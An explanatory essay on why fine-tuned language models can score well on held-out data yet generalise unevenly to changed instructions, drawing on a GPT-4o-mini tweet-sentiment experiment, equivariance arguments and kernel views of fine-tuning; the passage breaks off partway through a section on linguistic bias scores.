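# Why fine-tuned models can learn a dataset's latent structure yet generalise unevenly to changed instructions

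## The problem: a high validation score and uneven transfer

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a fairly small set of examples, so that it takes on a particular task or manner. It follows pre-training, which is much longer and uses a very large body of text. Companies fine-tune models to sort messages or flag dangerous requests, and safety researchers sometimes do it to find out how well a model can perform a task. Both groups usually judge the result by the model's score on examples kept out of the training. A model can score close to perfectly on those examples and still fail when the instruction changes.

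A 2024 experiment shows the problem at about the smallest possible scale. A researcher fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label tweets as positive or negative in sentiment, using a prompt that did not mention sentiment. The prompt began with "Evaluate the following text", gave the tweet, and ended with "Output only your evaluation". GPT-4o-mini can already label sentiment when someone asks it to, but without fine-tuning it does not do so in response to this prompt. The training examples therefore only had to show the model which task to do. Researchers call this elicitation, which means prompting or fine-tuning a model to show the best performance it is capable of.

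The training set held 256 tweets, balanced between positive and negative. The researcher made four versions of it that differed only in the encoding, meaning the output tokens that stood for the two answers. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one.) Every label was a single token for GPT-4o-mini, so the model had to choose only one token to answer. The researcher did three separate fine-tuning runs on each version, then tested the models on the training tweets, on new tweets under the same prompt, on a French translation of both prompt and tweets, and on a prompt that asked for the evaluation "with a twist", which meant the model was to output the opposite answer.

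| Label for positive / negative | New tweets, same prompt | French | "Output the opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | learned | carried over | some checkpoints obeyed |
| Positive / Negative | learned | carried over | some checkpoints obeyed |
| 0 / 1 | learned | carried over | no checkpoint obeyed |
| Horizontal / Vertical | learned | carried over | no checkpoint obeyed |

All four encodings produced models that did well on new tweets and on French ones (the models with word labels could answer in either language). Only the two natural encodings, 1/0 and Positive/Negative, produced at least one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that could handle the inverted instruction. The models that failed chose the wrong label rather than producing garbled output, since every model put nearly all its probability on the two permitted labels.

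The reversed encoding is the most informative row. A model trained to write 0 for a positive tweet should write 1 when told to give the opposite. Because 1 is also the conventional label for positive, a model could pass by falling back on convention, without understanding the word "opposite". No checkpoint trained on this encoding passed. Some of the 1/0 models did, although they had to go against both their training examples and the convention. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to a general pull towards familiar labels.

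The evidence is thin, though, as the researcher acknowledged. It comes from one small, uniform dataset and one base model, with single-token answers and no room for the model to reason before answering. A more varied dataset might not show the effect. The researcher also focused on each run's peak performance. This makes sense for testing whether an encoding can ever produce a model that follows instructions, and it makes the two failures more convincing, because stopping training earlier or later would not have prevented them. But peak performance is a poor guide to the results someone will get by fine-tuning once and deploying the last checkpoint.

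### What the model brought with it and what 256 tweets added

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in text. Predicting how an angry review continues depends on noticing that the review is angry, so over enough text the model learns to make that distinction without being taught what sentiment is. It learns many others the same way, in French as well as English. The resulting model is good at predicting text but may not be good at following requests.

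Developers therefore usually add a stage of instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of instructions and suitable responses across many tasks. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the original work on the method used 62 datasets with up to 30,000 examples from each, on the order of a million pairs in total. To find out whether the model would also follow instructions for other tasks, the researchers left one type of task, such as translation, out of the training and then tested the model on it. Larger models improved on the omitted task too, but small models did not, possibly because the training tasks used up all their capacity. GPT-4o-mini had already been through training of this general kind before it was fine-tuned on tweets.

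The tweet experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. For a prompt x with the correct answer y, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise log P(y | x), the log of the probability the model gives to that answer, summed over all the examples. Each answer was one token long, so a full pass through the data gave the model 256 graded tokens to learn from, a tiny number compared with pre-training.

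OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* defines an epoch as one full pass through the training data, and the batch size as the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights. The researcher set the batch size to 256, the size of the whole dataset, so each epoch was a single update averaged over every training tweet. This is an unusual setting for such a small dataset. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the default batch size on Microsoft's version of the service is 0.2% of the training examples, or about one tweet here, and the maximum is 256.

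Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA. B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they contain far fewer trainable numbers. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, W can be 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they have about 49,000. B starts at zero, so before the first update the model behaves exactly as it did without the add-on. Over the whole of GPT-3, the trainable part can be as little as 0.01% of the original.

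Microsoft uses LoRA for the fine-tuning it sells, including for GPT-4o-mini. The researcher used OpenAI's own service, so the tweet models may well have been LoRA models too, but that is a guess. Whether they were probably matters little for learning the task. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, though in some settings large batches hurt it more. Both methods reached their best loss with smaller batches, so it would be worth repeating the tweet experiment with a batch size of 8 or 16 before attributing the uneven transfer entirely to the labels.

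The 256 tweets would be far too few for a model that started from random weights, but they can be enough for a pre-trained one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Such a small change is unlikely to install a new skill. It more plausibly selects one that the model already has, though exactly what it selects is still an open question.

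### What a validation score covers

Anyone who trains a model divides the examples into sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use a validation set, which the model does not learn from, to follow progress and choose among checkpoints. Ideally, they leave a test set untouched until they have made those choices, because the best of several checkpoints on a given set looks slightly better on that set than it really is. People often use "validation" and "test" loosely, but that matters less here than the fact that all the sets normally come from one collection of examples, split at random.

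A split of this kind guards against overfitting, in which the model fits peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. A model that had memorised 256 tweets and their labels would score perfectly on those and near 50% on new ones. Microsoft advises its customers to watch the two curves and suspect overfitting when they diverge. The tweet models passed this check under all four encodings. They had learned the latent structure of the data, which is the rule that generates the answers, here "label the text by its sentiment". This rule was the same in each version of the dataset, apart from the names of the answers.

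But the new tweets were also in English and had the same prompt and labels as the training tweets. Testing on them is in-distribution validation, because the held-out examples are constructed in the same way as the training examples, down to the instruction and format. Out-of-distribution transfer is performance on examples that differ from every training example in some respect that never varied in training. A furious tweet about an airline and a happy one about a wedding look very different to a person, but both are in-distribution because topic and mood varied across the training set. Adding a few words to the instruction for the airline tweet makes the example out-of-distribution, because the instruction never varied. The training examples therefore contain no evidence of what should happen when the instruction changes. They fit "do what the instruction asks" and "report the sentiment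 whatever the instruction asks" equally well.

Researchers have long complained that held-out scores can overstate a model's ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that held-out data often contain the same biases as the training data, and introduced CheckList, a set of behavioural tests, to find errors that those biases hide. RoBERTa, an earlier language model fine-tuned on a standard sentiment dataset, had a held-out accuracy of 94.8%. It still misclassified 30.2% of test sentences in which a negation and the positive word it negated stood some distance apart, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." BERT, a similar model, scored only about two points lower on the held-out set, at 92.7%, but got 74% of these sentences wrong.

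Standard fine-tuning advice makes the blind spot larger. OpenAI advises customers to take the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning and include them in every training example, and to keep all examples in the format they expect to use later. This is sound advice for someone who controls the prompt, and it saves data. But it also keeps the instruction constant, so validation examples drawn from the same file cannot show whether the model still responds to it. Microsoft also warns that the system message, the standing instruction at the head of a conversation, must be the same in use as in training, or the model might not perform as expected. In the tweet experiment, however, the researcher trained with a distinctive but uninformative system message, and changing it afterwards made no difference.

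### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

The French test and the inverted test are both out of distribution, but they check different things. Translating a tweet and its prompt is an answer-preserving change, like paraphrasing the instruction or using a new layout, because the sentiment stays the same. "Output the opposite" is an answer-changing instruction that reverses the correct answer for the same tweet.

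CheckList already contained a version of this distinction. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that RoBERTa's prediction became noticeably more positive in 13.2% of cases. Their models each had only one task and took no instructions, so the tests changed only the text being judged. When a language model takes its task from the prompt, changes to the instruction can be tested too.

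Suppose that a fine-tuned model ignores the instruction and labels the sentiment of any text with 95% accuracy. It will score 95% on the validation set and about 95% under every paraphrase of the instruction. No number of paraphrases, or other changes that preserve the correct answer, can distinguish it from a model that follows the instruction. The inverted instruction can, because the model that ignores it scores 5% and a model that follows it scores near 95%. A score near 50% means either that the model follows the instruction some of the time or that the instruction has disrupted its labelling.

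Other work suggests that this can happen in practice. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction, and then tested them on paraphrases of it. Instruction sensitivity, the standard deviation of a model's score across differently worded instructions for the same task, fell by about 54–71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It showed no clear change at 8 billion, where it was already low. Fine-tuning on a single instruction can therefore make a model steadier under rewording, but either a better grasp of the task or a growing tendency to ignore the prompt would produce that result. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that their fine-tuned classifiers handled rewording and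 new answer labels well but sometimes kept answering the old question when given a new one.

A low score on an inverted instruction does not by itself show, however, that fine-tuning caused the failure. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran much the same test on Qwen3.5 models that had received no further training after their developer's instruction tuning. They asked for the sentiment of a text, then for the opposite sentiment, and counted how often a model that had got the first answer right repeated it for the second. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so on 94–98% of texts, depending on the dataset, and the largest, with 27 billion, on 2–9%. If someone fine-tuned the smallest model and it then failed the inversion, that result alone would not show that the fine-tuning was responsible. They would need to compare the tuned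 model's score with the untuned model's. In the tweet experiment, the bare prompt does not specify that the task is to evaluate sentiment, so a fair baseline for the untuned model would have to name the task and the labels and then ask for the opposite.

### Three claims

The researcher generalised from the tweets to the claim that presentation affects transfer. Presentation here means the wording, layout, answer labels and anything else about how a task is written that can change without changing its content. Two datasets can share a latent structure and yield equally good validation scores, yet produce models that behave differently under a new instruction. The experiment supports this directly, but only for one task and four sets of labels. An exact replication would need to start its fine-tuning jobs before 6 January 2027, when even active customers will no longer be able to create new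 ones, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

The researcher attributed this to pre-training. A learner with random weights would have no reason to prefer 1 over 0 as the label for "positive", but a pre-trained model does. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it never varied the pre-training. GPT-4o-mini had also been through instruction tuning, which is at least as likely to be the source of its willingness to output the opposite of something on request. A safer conclusion is that what the model learned before the 256 tweets determined how it generalised from them. The researcher hoped to use this by searching for training examples that favour the general rule, but has had little success so far.

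The last claim is about evaluations meant to establish the most a model can do. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model in one format and reports the score as a ceiling, someone else, perhaps one of many people trying things at random, may find a format that works much better. The same researcher had earlier found signs of this in GPT-3.5's chess, where the notation used for the moves mattered. Evaluations would have to account for such differences before anyone could treat their scores as limits. The researcher had tried to overturn some past evaluations this way, without success, and was relieved.

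## Why the training examples do not settle which rule is learned

In the tweet experiment, a model could follow the instruction or ignore it and still fit every training example. Let s be the tweet's sentiment (+1 for positive, −1 for negative) and i the instruction (+1 for an ordinary evaluation, −1 for the opposite). The correct answer is s·i, but i was always +1 in training, so always answering s fits just as well. Training on more tweets with the same prompt would not distinguish the two rules.

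Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, put this in a general form. They considered rules that take d inputs, x₁ to x_d, each of them +1 or −1, and a training set in which x₁ always equals 1. If a rule f fits that training set, then so does

f(x) + (1 − x₁)·Δ(x)

for any function Δ at all, because 1 − x₁ is zero throughout training. With ten inputs there are 512 combinations in which x₁ is −1, and the training data leave the answer to each of them open. Abbe and colleagues deliberately gave the learner every combination in which x₁ is 1, so neither noise nor a shortage of data has any part in the problem.

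### Generalising into a direction the data never took

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls this kind of generalisation hyperpolation. He distinguishes three cases by where a new point lies in relation to a set of data points. Estimating the new point's value is interpolation if the point is a weighted average of the data points, with no negative weights. It is extrapolation if reaching the point takes negative weights but the weights still add up to one, so the point lies beyond the data in a direction along which the data already vary. It is hyperpolation if the point lies off the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the data span.

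In Ord's main example, scientists know the curve cos(√(x² + 400)) exactly along one line and want to extend it to a plane with coordinates x and y. The easiest extension repeats the same curve at every value of y. Since 400 is 20², another extension is the circular ripple cos(√(x² + y²)), which matches the curve along a line 20 units from the ripple's centre. The ripple has a simpler formula than the curve because it has no arbitrary constant, and Ord conjectures that it is the best extension available. Even so, the centre of the ripple could lie on either side of the line, and scientists who do not know where their line runs in the plane cannot tell which side from the curve.

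In the tweet experiment, the lazy extension is "report the sentiment whatever the instruction asks". Ord's ripple can be recovered even though y never changes, because the line crosses the ripple at many distances from its centre and so the data contain evidence about its shape. The tweets contain no comparable evidence about how the instruction affects the label. A person who read the 256 examples would probably still expect "output the opposite" to reverse the labels, but that expectation comes from knowing what instructions are for. Ord makes the same point about continuing a photograph of autumn leaves into a film. A single frame doesn't show whether the leaves are falling or rising, so the viewer has to rely on knowing how time runs to conclude that they should fall.

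He also notes that all these kinds of generalisation can be put as Bayesian inference, which gives a compact way to state the difficulty. For two rules R₁ and R₂ and training data D,

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both rules give every training answer the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1, and training leaves the odds unchanged. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a guide to what can make one rule more likely than the other. If a fine-tuned model is more likely to follow one of the two rules, the difference must come from its starting weights or from how training changes them.

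Whether a change counts as hyperpolation also depends on the coordinates used to describe the examples. In raw tokens, a French tweet lies far from anything that English tweets span. But if a layer of the model represents angry French and English tweets similarly, the French tweet may lie among the training examples in that layer. This may be why the French test was so much easier than the inverted one, although nobody examined the tweet models' internal representations to check.

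### What a learner prefers when it starts from nothing

Some networks tend to learn simple rules even when they are trained from scratch. Abbe and colleagues measured the simplicity of a rule by its degree, the largest number of inputs it multiplies together in any one term. "Answer s" has degree 1 and "answer s·i" has degree 2. They proved that certain simple networks learn the rule that fits the data with the least weight on high-degree terms, and found the same tendency in experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one of their examples, x₁ is always 1 in training and the true rule is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. The simplest rule that fits is x₂ + x₃x₄, which drops x₁.

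A learner of this kind would therefore ignore the instruction and fail the inversion every time. The preference can also lead it to choose a simpler rule over the true one, even when the true rule is only slightly more complicated. In one case, the target was the majority vote of three voters, and the training data left out every case in which the first two both voted no. The predicted result was a rule of degree 2, while the majority rule has degree 3.

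This preference for low-degree rules may not carry over directly to language models. Abbe and colleagues found that it can weaken with large learning rates, in some architectures, and when the true rule depends on many inputs. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) shows that it also depends on how the inputs are encoded. When inputs take more than two values and are encoded as plain integers, transformers may not learn the lowest-degree rule. Some checkpoints trained on the 1/0 labels did obey "output the opposite", so they cannot simply have ignored the instruction.

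### Why random weights cannot tell the labels apart

The tweet researcher attributed the differences between encodings to pre-training. A proof supports part of this explanation by establishing that a learner starting from random weights would not show such differences. The proof relies on a property of training algorithms called equivariance.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, define it as follows. A training algorithm A takes a data distribution D and returns a function A(D) from inputs to answers. Let g be a transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation or a reordering, and let g(D) be the same data with every input x replaced by g(x) and every answer left alone. The algorithm is equivariant under a group G of transformations if, for every g in G,

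A(D) =ᵈ A(g(D)) ∘ g.

The right-hand side means training on the transformed data, then transforming each test input before giving it to the trained model. The sign =ᵈ means equal in distribution. Training involves chance, at least in the starting weights, so A(D) is a random function. The two sides must have the same probability of producing any given function, but they need not agree in any single run. Andrew Ng began the study of this property in 2004 and observed that if an algorithm with this property can learn a function f, it can learn every transformed version of f equally well.

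Equivariance here is a property of the training procedure, and the network itself need not have it. Rotating the input to a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer, generally changes the output. But the training procedure is equivariant under rotations if the weights start as independent Gaussian random numbers and the network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error on a few examples at a time).

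For a language model, the relevant transformation is a relabelling of the vocabulary. Suppose the model turns each token t into an embedding vector E_t, and the rest of the network, with weights ψ, turns the embeddings of a prompt into a single vector h. The score of a possible next token v is U_v·h, where U_v is v's output weight vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let σ be a permutation of the vocabulary. Applying σ to a text replaces each token t with σ(t). Applying σ to the model's weights θ assigns the vectors E_t and U_t to σ(t) and leaves ψ unchanged.

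The argument assumes that the starting embeddings and output weights are independent random draws, from the same distribution for every token. It also assumes that the optimiser treats all tokens alike, as stochastic gradient descent and the more common Adam both do when every token has the same settings.

1. The relabelled model assigns the relabelled text exactly the old probabilities: p_σθ(σ(y) | σ(x)) = p_θ(y | x). The middle of the network receives the same vectors in the same order, so it computes the same h.
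2. The two losses are therefore equal, and the gradient for the relabelled problem is the old gradient with its entries moved in the same way. One update on σ(D) from σθ leads to the relabelled version of the weights that one update on D from θ would reach. The same holds after any number of updates.
3. The random start is as likely to be σθ as θ, since all tokens draw their vectors from the same distribution. So every training run on D has an equally likely mirror image on σ(D).

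*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves a result closely related to the second step for a simplified transformer, also by relabelling the input and output weights together. It makes the stricter assumption that every relabelling leaves the starting weights exactly unchanged. Training then preserves that symmetry.

The four encodings in the tweet experiment are a slightly easier case. The model produces one token and its training error depends only on that token, so permuting the output weights is enough, and the embeddings and tweets can stay the same. (If a model uses the same vectors for its embeddings and output weights, the argument also requires that the labels never occur in the prompts.) Swapping the output weights of "1" and "0" turns the natural encoding into the reversed one, and another permutation turns it into Horizontal/Vertical. A learner that started from random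 weights would therefore have had the same expected accuracy under all four encodings, both on new tweets and under the inverted instruction. If the differences in the experiment were systematic, something GPT-4o-mini had learned beforehand must have caused them. With three runs per encoding, chance could still account for part of them.

### Why the French for "good" would mean nothing

The second consequence concerns tokens that never occur in the training data. Let σ move only those tokens. Then σ(D) is D itself, since there is nothing in it to relabel, and the definition of equivariance becomes

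A(D) =ᵈ A(D) ∘ σ.

Let σ swap the French words "bon" and "mauvais" ("good" and "bad"), and suppose that neither occurs in the English training tweets. If the trained model labels "C'est bon" positive with probability q, then it also labels "C'est mauvais" positive with probability q. The first label is right with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so the expected accuracy over the pair is ½, whatever q is and however many English tweets the model trained on. A training run might label both sentences correctly by luck, but it is equally likely to label both incorrectly.

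In practice, French and English tweets share some tokens, including those for emoji, names, pieces of words, and words spelled the same in both languages, such as "excellent". A learner with no knowledge of French could use these to do somewhat better than chance, but it could not come close to a model that already represents "bon" and "good" in similar ways.

The same reasoning applies to the inverted instruction, because "opposite" did not appear in the training prompts either. If it was also absent from the tweets, a model trained from random weights would, on average, respond to "output the opposite of your evaluation" exactly as it would to the same sentence with any other unseen word in place of "opposite". Both out-of-distribution tests therefore depend on earlier learning. The French test requires a learned link between words in two languages, and the inverted test requires one between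 a word and an operation on the answer.

A network trained from scratch can sometimes handle unfamiliar tokens. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the answer depends on how symbols relate to each other. The simplest is to answer +1 for a repeated symbol, such as AA, and −1 for two different ones, such as AB. After training on some letters, the model has to judge pairs of new letters, such as CC and CD. They used permutation equivariance to prove that fully connected networks fail at this, no matter how much data they train on. Transformers can succeed. For a simplified, very wide transformer in which only the last layer trains, the error on unseen symbols is at most of order √(1/n) + √(1/ρ), where n is the number of examples and ρ measures how many different symbols the examples use, so the bound is small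 only when both are large.

This is consistent with the French argument. Swapping letters turns CC into another repeated pair, so a learner can ignore which letters appear and still be right, but swapping "bon" and "mauvais" reverses the right answer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found that transformers with large embeddings fail when the answer itself is an unseen symbol, even if they only have to copy it. A modification that adds one trainable parameter to each attention head fixes this.

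This argument assumes that the vectors for "bon" and "mauvais" are exchangeable draws from one distribution. Pre-training removes that assumption, because predicting a great deal of French text has shaped the two vectors. The first two steps of the proof still hold, so relabelling the data and the pre-trained weights together would produce the same behaviour under new names. In practice, people relabel only the data and keep the weights. Pre-training is therefore a form of symmetry breaking, in that the model can treat differently options that an untrained learner treats alike. The proof shows only that such a difference is possible, and its direction and size depend on the weights.

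### How one training step changes other answers

A short calculation connects the weights to the rule that fine-tuning selects. Suppose that the model takes one small gradient step of size η to make the answer y to the prompt x more likely. Its weights change by η∇log p(y | x), where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all the weights. How does the probability of some other answer y′ to some other prompt x′ change? To first order, any change in the weights alters log p(y′ | x′) by the inner product of that change with ∇log p(y′ | x′), so

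Δ log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η ⟨∇log p(y | x), ∇log p(y′ | x′)⟩.

The inner product measures how much the two answers depend on the same weights in the same direction. Training on the first answer makes the second more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the second. The approximation has an error of order η².

With two possible answers the formula becomes simpler still. Let F(x) be the score of the label "1" minus the score of "0", and call K(x, x′) = ⟨∇F(x), ∇F(x′)⟩ the overlap between two prompts. A step that trains the model to answer "1" to x then changes log p("1" | x′) by

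η · p("0" | x) · p("0" | x′) · K(x, x′).

The first probability measures how wrong the model is on the training example, so the example's effect on every other prompt shrinks as the model learns it. The sign of that effect depends only on K. Let x be a positive English tweet with the ordinary prompt. If x′ is its French translation, the model should answer "1" again, so K must be positive. If x′ is the same English tweet with "output the opposite", the model should answer "0", so K must be negative. A model that treats all prompts about the same tweet as similar will answer "1" in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

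Ren and Sutherland built a general account of fine-tuning on this calculation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). They split the effect of a training step into a product of three matrices, −η·𝒜·𝒦·𝒢. 𝒢 is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the correct answer. The overlap matrix 𝒦 carries the effect over to the other prompt, and 𝒜 adjusts it so that the probabilities there still sum to one. When an answer has many tokens, their effects add up.

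Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates the product with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network becomes more likely to answer "4" to an image of a 9, because the two look alike, while its answer to a 0 barely changes. Training on one example can therefore spread its answer to similar inputs for which that answer is wrong.

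The thesis reports something similar in language models. Ren fine-tuned six models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and tracked how likely the models were to give several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the correct response became more likely at first and less likely later, while scrambled, ungrammatical versions became steadily less likely. But the correct response to a different training prompt became more likely throughout training. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a possible explanation of some hallucinations. The result is also relevant to changed instructions, because it shows that fine-tuning can make a response more likely even after prompts it does not answer.

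### When the overlaps stay fixed

The formula covers a single step. To predict the result of a whole fine-tuning run from the starting weights, the overlaps have to stay roughly constant as the weights move. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when they do. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties. One is linearisation, which means that the first-order approximation describes the change in the output well. The other is fixed features, which means that the gradient for each input stays close to what it was before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's output is then approximately

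F(x′) ≈ F₀(x′) + Σⱼ αⱼ K(x′, xⱼ),

where F₀ is the pre-trained model's output, the sum runs over the training examples xⱼ, and fine-tuning determines only the weights αⱼ. The pre-trained model supplies K, which is known as the neural tangent kernel. Under these conditions everything that fine-tuning adds to the model's response to a new instruction passes through overlaps that existed before the first training example.

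Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa with 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples of each label and repeating each test on five samples of the data. They set the thresholds by hand, counting a task as solved, for instance, if the kernel formula reached at least 90% of the performance of real fine-tuning. The formula solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of them consistently showed kernel behaviour. On a standard sentiment dataset with 16 examples per label, ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel 88.3%. On a task that sorts questions by type, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%.

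The failed tasks tended to have unnatural prompts or labels. The question-sorting prompt was only a colon, and in two other failed tasks the prompts and labels produced ungrammatical sentences. Malladi and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. It predicts kernel behaviour in very wide networks when the prompt turns the task into one the model can almost do after pre-training, so that fine-tuning has little error left to correct. They conjecture that when the prompt or labels are unnatural, the model has to change more, and its gradients change as a result.

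If that is right, the approximation should be least reliable for encodings like Horizontal/Vertical, which is a problem because those are the cases in which the transfer failed. The bare prompt "Evaluate the following text" should also make it less reliable, since GPT-4o-mini did not label sentiment in response to that prompt before fine-tuning. A large learning rate can also make the approximation fail. On a news-sorting task, the kernel worked well, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the kernel to describe the training of some of the fine-tuned models.

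The choice of optimiser also matters. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each derivative, and Malladi and colleagues derived a different kernel for this case. They also cite later work reporting that no kernel describes the late stages of Adam with large batches. LoRA is less of a concern, because they proved that if full fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a large enough add-on has nearly the same kernel.

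More recent work relaxes the requirement that the kernel stay constant. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel of a large language model changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the original that can exceed 0.99. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, which could in principle show when the approximation is reliable.

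Neither result shows what happens when the instruction changes. The large entries of a kernel matrix dominate its cosine similarity, so the similarity could stay above 0.99 even if the few entries that link ordinary prompts to inverted ones changed sign. Ren's thesis relies on a weaker assumption, that the ranking of the overlaps stays about the same during training. This held in the digit experiment after about the first 30 passes through the data. But a stable ranking is not enough to predict an inversion, which depends on whether an overlap is positive or negative.

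### Two routes to the same score

The following example is an illustration and does not describe measurements on any real model. It uses s and i as before, and a model whose output is

c₁u₁·s·i + c₂u₂·s.

The model answers "positive" if the output is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The first term is a route that follows the instruction, and the second is a route that ignores it. Pre-training sets c₁ and c₂. Fine-tuning changes only u₁ and u₂, which both start at zero. Every training example has i = 1.

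On the training examples the output is (c₁u₁ + c₂u₂)·s. The loss depends on u₁ and u₂ only through the sum in brackets, so its derivative with respect to u₁ is some number times c₁, and its derivative with respect to u₂ is the same number times c₂. At every step the two weights therefore grow in the ratio c₁ to c₂. After any amount of training u₁ = a·c₁ and u₂ = a·c₂, for some positive number a that grows as training goes on, and the output is

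a·(c₁²·i + c₂²)·s.

With the ordinary instruction this is a(c₁² + c₂²)·s, which always has the right sign. The inverted instruction changes it to a(c₂² − c₁²)·s and changes the correct answer to −s, so the model is right only if c₁ is larger than c₂.

| | c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, ordinary instruction | 5a·s | 5a·s |
| Validation accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Output, inverted instruction | −3a·s | 3a·s |
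| Accuracy, inverted instruction | 100% | 0% |

The two models have the same accuracy, and because c₁² + c₂² is 5 in both, they also have the same loss on every training and validation example after every step. Their training curves are identical, so no one could use them to tell which model would obey the inversion.

The overlap formula gives the same answer. The derivatives of the output with respect to u₁ and u₂ are c₁·s·i and c₂·s, so the overlap between a tweet under the ordinary instruction and the same tweet under the inverted one is c₂² − c₁². This has to be negative, which it is exactly when c₁ is larger than c₂.

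The condition is fairly robust. If the optimiser uses only the signs of the derivatives, as Adam roughly does early on, u₁ and u₂ grow equally fast. The inverted output is then a(c₂ − c₁)·s, which has the right sign in the same cases. If c₁ and c₂ are also trained, and the steps are very small, the two routes' contributions to the output keep the ratio of the original c₁² to c₂², so the stronger route at the start remains stronger.

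The starting point matters more. Suppose that c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, but that u₁ starts at 1 because the model already follows the instruction to some extent. After training has added a·c₁ and a·c₂ as before, the output under the ordinary instruction is (1 + 5a)·s, which is correct from the beginning. The output under the inverted instruction is (3a − 1)·s, which is correct only while a is below ⅓. Early checkpoints therefore follow the inversion and later ones do not, although validation accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

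In a real model, c₁ would measure how strongly the output responds to small weight changes along the pathways that combine a text's sentiment with the prompt's request. c₂ would measure the response along pathways that run from sentiment to label regardless of the request. Both would depend on the labels. GPT-4o-mini plausibly had a well-developed pathway from "the user wants this text rated" to "1" or "Positive", but none to "Horizontal", so the quickest way to learn the unusual labels was to attach them directly to the sentiment. That would fit the results, but two adjustable numbers per encoding can fit any pattern of passes and failures, so the fit is not evidence for the explanation. Testing it would require computing gradients from GPT-4o-mini's weights, which OpenAI has not released.

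The example also assumes that the model recognises the instruction as inverted. If the words "with a twist" move the model's internal version of i only from 1 to −0.2, the first model in the table gives an output of a(1 − 0.8)·s, or 0.2a·s, and also fails, even though its instruction-following route is the stronger one. It succeeds only if i falls below −0.25. Real models also have far more than two routes, and the routes share weights, so strengthening one can strengthen or damage another. The example leaves this out, along with the possibility that a model handles an inversion in one wording and misses it in another.

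## Checking how far the base model decides the outcome

In the two-route example, the model followed the inverted instruction only if c₁ was larger than c₂, and pre-training had fixed both numbers. To test directly whether pre-training decides the outcome, a tester needs several base models (the models that fine-tuning starts from) with different pre-training, which the tweet experiment did not have. The tester fine-tunes them all the same way and compares them on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers. Pre-training is expensive, so most such tests use small models.

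### Models learn a feature long before they rely on it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the". Training sentences labelled 1 have both features and those labelled 0 have neither, so either feature predicts the labels perfectly. The test sentences have only one of the two features.

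Their linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the answers that the linguistic rule would give:

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

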